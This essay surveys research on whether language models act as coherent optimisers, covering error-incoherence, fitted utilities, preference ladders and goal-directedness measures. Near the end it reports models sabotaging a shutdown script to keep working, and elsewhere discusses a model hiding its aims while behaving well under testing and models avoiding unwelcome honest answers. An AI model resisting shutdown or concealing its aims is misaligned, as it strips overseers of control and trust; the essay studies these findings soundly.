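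To test a network, the researchers started it from 4,096 points and let it follow its own predictions for 2,048 steps, so early mistakes affected every later step. Larger networks ended up closer to the minimum. Both bias and variance fell as the networks grew, but bias fell faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The researchers concluded that larger networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably.

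The networks always took the step they rated most likely, so each starting point led to a fixed path. The variance came from the different starting points, which makes the experiment a fairly direct test of Flint's definition. By that definition, the larger networks were better optimisers, even though they scored higher for error-incoherence.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, makes the related objection that the smaller networks had a large bias because they could not follow the path, not because they were aiming at something else. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether a very capable system would pursue the wrong goal.

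### Dynamical systems that people must train to optimise

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as the weather or moving billiard balls. A language model fits this description because the text so far determines the probability of each possible next word, and the word the model adds becomes part of the text. This process does not require the text to move towards any target.

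Hägele and colleagues argue that developers have to train a language model to act as an optimiser, just as they have to train it to do what people want. They write that systems that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. Roughly, a system picked at random has no chance of being one of them, just as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly one half. They also expect this training to get harder as models acquire more abilities, because there are more possible states and actions to constrain.

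*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* quotes a rebuttal by Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4.5. The rebuttal is that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. Training pushes models towards useful behaviour, so developers aren't picking systems at random.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*, replied that Claude was correct and that this was the point, because almost every interesting property has measure zero and developers have to work hard to produce any of them. This is a fair defence of a modest claim, but that claim doesn't tell us whether capable models will be optimisers, since companies are already working hard to build systems that complete long and difficult tasks.

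Sohl-Dickstein also argued that companies try to reduce a model's total error and ignore how the remaining error divides into bias and variance. A perfectly trained model would pursue exactly the objective it was trained on, so the important question is how an imperfect one fails. That question is reasonable to study, but it differs from whether a model optimises when it succeeds.

### What error-incoherence leaves out

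Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They expect consistent errors, however, from goals that developers trained into a model by mistake.

Critics objected that the measurements don't support this picture because error-incoherence isn't what people normally mean by incoherence. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost always right, but it scores nearly 1, which counts as almost completely incoherent.

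The score can mislead when a model is usually right, because it can be high even if all the model's mistakes are identical. Suppose a model attempts a multiple-choice question 30 times, gets it right 27 times and chooses the same wrong option the other three times. With the version of the measure based on squared distances, the squared bias is 0.02 and the variance is 0.18, so the error-incoherence is 0.9.

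Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model and said the measure describes only the make-up of the error, not its size. He would still prefer the model with the tiny bias, because its failures would be less likely to serve one purpose across many copies or over a long time. Another of the researchers conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence", which later versions replace with "error-incoherence".

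The measure can also penalise deliberate variety. Someone playing rock, paper, scissors against a clever opponent should choose at random, and a novelist may want a different suggestion each time. In both cases, an observer who expected one fixed answer would mistake good performance for inconsistency.

The disagreement matters most for a model that hides its aims. Sohl-Dickstein said that such a model's hidden aim would show up as bias, because the model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But if the model behaved well whenever it was tested, researchers would see only its ordinary mistakes.

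One commenter defended the approach by considering a system that became highly competent before it acquired the right goal. Such a system would competently pursue the wrong goal, so it should fail consistently, like a game-playing agent that learned to move right instead of going for a coin. Mostly random failures would then be evidence against this kind of system. The commenter thought the paper's evidence was extremely weak, which seems about right.

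Newer results suggest that the balance between bias and variance depends heavily on the task. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found that when groups of models estimated quantities, consistent bias accounted for 86–94% of the squared error and variance for the rest. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that when a model answers the same question repeatedly, its wrong answers tend to cluster on one option. The clustering was stronger in larger models and in models designed for reasoning.

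A model can also give varied answers without contradicting itself, because a question may have several reasonable readings or the model may be indifferent between the options. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) therefore asked questions with high stakes or clearly desirable answers, and used a judge to group each model's answers into positions that could not all be true. The leading models did well, though the paper doesn't claim to prove them coherent. Models given further training on narrow material often contradicted themselves.

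### Ranking crows, companies and chatbots

The idea behind *The Hot Mess of AI* came from a survey that Sohl-Dickstein carried out in 2023 with 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, living things, well-known people and organisations. Five ranked these entities by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence, with one person doing two of the three tasks. Within each category, the entities that were ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

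Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and pointed out several weaknesses. The participants had similar backgrounds, and they largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have found clever entities harder to understand. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people can't tell what it is trying to do.

The instructions probably contributed to the disagreement because they combined two criteria, how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function and how far it avoids undermining itself. An entity can rate differently on the two. For example, a person who successfully pursues six unrelated hobbies doesn't fit a simple utility function, but isn't undermining any of the hobbies.

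A system with low coherence can still have a large influence on the world. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share of it that works towards the same end. A system with 10 units of capability that uses 90% of them coherently has 9 effective units, while one with 100 units that uses half of them coherently has 50. Humanity, for example, is incoherent but has changed the planet a great deal.

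### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

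They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some wavering. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

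The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles like the one the dean exploited. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. Their preferences between gambles also came closer to expected utility.

Mazeika and colleagues found some disturbing preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They also asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities apply beyond the original pairs, but the models only stated their choices and did not have to act on them.

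### Raising the stakes one step at a time

Fitting numbers to a set of choices is fairly easy, so Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested in *Incoherent Values?* whether a model's preferences carry over to modified options. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each to make a seven-step ladder. A ladder about religion, for instance, might run from a country that tolerates private worship to one that protects every form of worship. They compared each step with 30 unrelated outcomes. As the option improves, a consistent model should never become less likely to choose it.

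Models asked to compare two steps of the same ladder chose the better one 97% of the time. When they compared the steps with the unrelated outcomes, however, only 59.5% of the series had no dips on average. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, although reasoning helped all three versions of GPT-5.4.

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Series without a dip, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
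| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The effect wasn't universal. Reasoning lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

This is a strict test, since a single dip in any of the six upward steps counts as a failure. If each step independently had a 92% chance of avoiding a dip, only 61% of series would pass. But the test is too lenient in passing flat series, so a model that always chose the unrelated outcome would get a perfect score without responding to the ladder. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest, had unusually flat results.

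Ajavi and colleagues reply that random wavering can't fully explain the dips, because they were most common on topics such as religion and personal freedom, where the training text contains disagreement. Their results are a good reason not to treat fitted utilities as an exact description of a model's values. But the models still responded to the ladders in a broadly sensible way, so the results don't show that the models have no preferences.

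*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models in five deployment contexts and found that the models' preferences changed substantially from one context to another. A utility function fitted in one context may therefore describe the model only in that context.

### Do the preferences affect what models do?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these utilities correctly predicted 94% of new choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant proposals, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged the best. Other language models compared the pieces of writing without knowing which outcome was on offer.

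Work done for a highly preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons with work done for a low-ranked one, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because when the researchers told them to make a strong effort, their work won 76.8% of the time. The sponsor did affect the work when its cause was harmful, as the models' work then won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no cause attached.

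This is strong evidence against the idea that a model will use whatever ability it has to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Unlike the prisoner with coherent plans, the models could have acted on their rankings but didn't.

There is better evidence of preferences about the work itself. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then begin or complete the one they chose. Given a short and a long version of the same task, the models tended to choose the short one more often for tedious tasks, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

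More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, which supports *Utility Engineering* on this point. Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't easily explain many of the preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. But the models chose only when the researchers offered a choice, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would seek more interesting work unprompted.

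*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) also found that when models chose between actions with uncertain results, the preferences inferred from those choices described their later actions much better than the preferences they had stated.

### Using the abilities they have

If a model does badly at a task, it may lack the necessary ability or it may not be using it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure for the mouse and the cheese doesn't separate these. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a measure that does:

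goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the model's abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give 15 cm on average, the model could reach 18 cm given its skill at measuring, and it builds a tower of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

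In the experiment, each measurement of a block had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. A model could reduce this error by averaging repeated measurements. For a 10 cm block, averaging 16 measurements would reduce it from 1 cm to 0.25 cm. Everitt and colleagues first gave each model only the measuring task, to find out how well it could measure. When measuring was part of a larger building task, every model took fewer measurements. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but then took only one.

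Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and most models clearly fell short on at least some tasks. The models kept roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests the measure captures a real property. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of its full abilities.

These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's replies. The low scores might also reflect other goals the models had learned, such as finishing quickly. A person who stops measuring to save time isn't necessarily less of an optimiser, since they may be pursuing two aims at once.

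Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, although the key no longer served any purpose.

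They also trained classifiers on the model's internal activity and used them to recover a rough map of the grid and some of the model's upcoming moves. These resemble the plans other researchers found in Sokoban networks. However, finding a plan inside a model doesn't show that the model compared that plan with others.

### Base models and trained agents

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all language models as the same kind of system. A base model, trained only to continue text, follows whatever its prompt implies, as the simulator account describes. In Ajavi and colleagues' test, the base version of GLM-4.5 produced series without a dip 10.1% of the time, while the further-trained version, with reasoning switched off, did so 79.5% of the time. The base model still tended to favour the stronger options, but its tendencies formed a much less orderly ranking.

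Developers train agents to keep working on a task. Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks and made the tower collapse partway through. The models that scored higher on the other tests generally tried harder to rebuild it. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* describes a more worrying experiment, in which models were told to solve a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. They often sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working. This looks like self-preservation, but the models might also have been trying to finish the problems and given too little weight to the instruction to allow shutdown.

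An agent's main target is usually in its instructions, where a user can change it with a few words. The same model can be asked for the tallest possible tower or for two equal towers, and it will use much the same skills for either. A trained language model is therefore highly retargetable in Flint's sense, more like a thermostat with a dial than a tree. But instructions don't fully determine how an agent acts. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that telling models to adopt different personas gave them recognisably different priorities. Agents with similar priorities could still act differently, because they planned differently or chose less consistently.

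Inconsistency is most harmful when an agent has only one attempt, as in Demski's control. An agent that makes an irreversible mistake halfway through a task can't start again with a better idea. In selection, where failed attempts do little harm, inconsistency can help. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt, and a proof checker rejects all the wrong ones. After 100 attempts, the chance of having a correct proof is 99.4%. If the model instead made the same mistake every time, it would have no error-incoherence, but all 100 attempts would fail.
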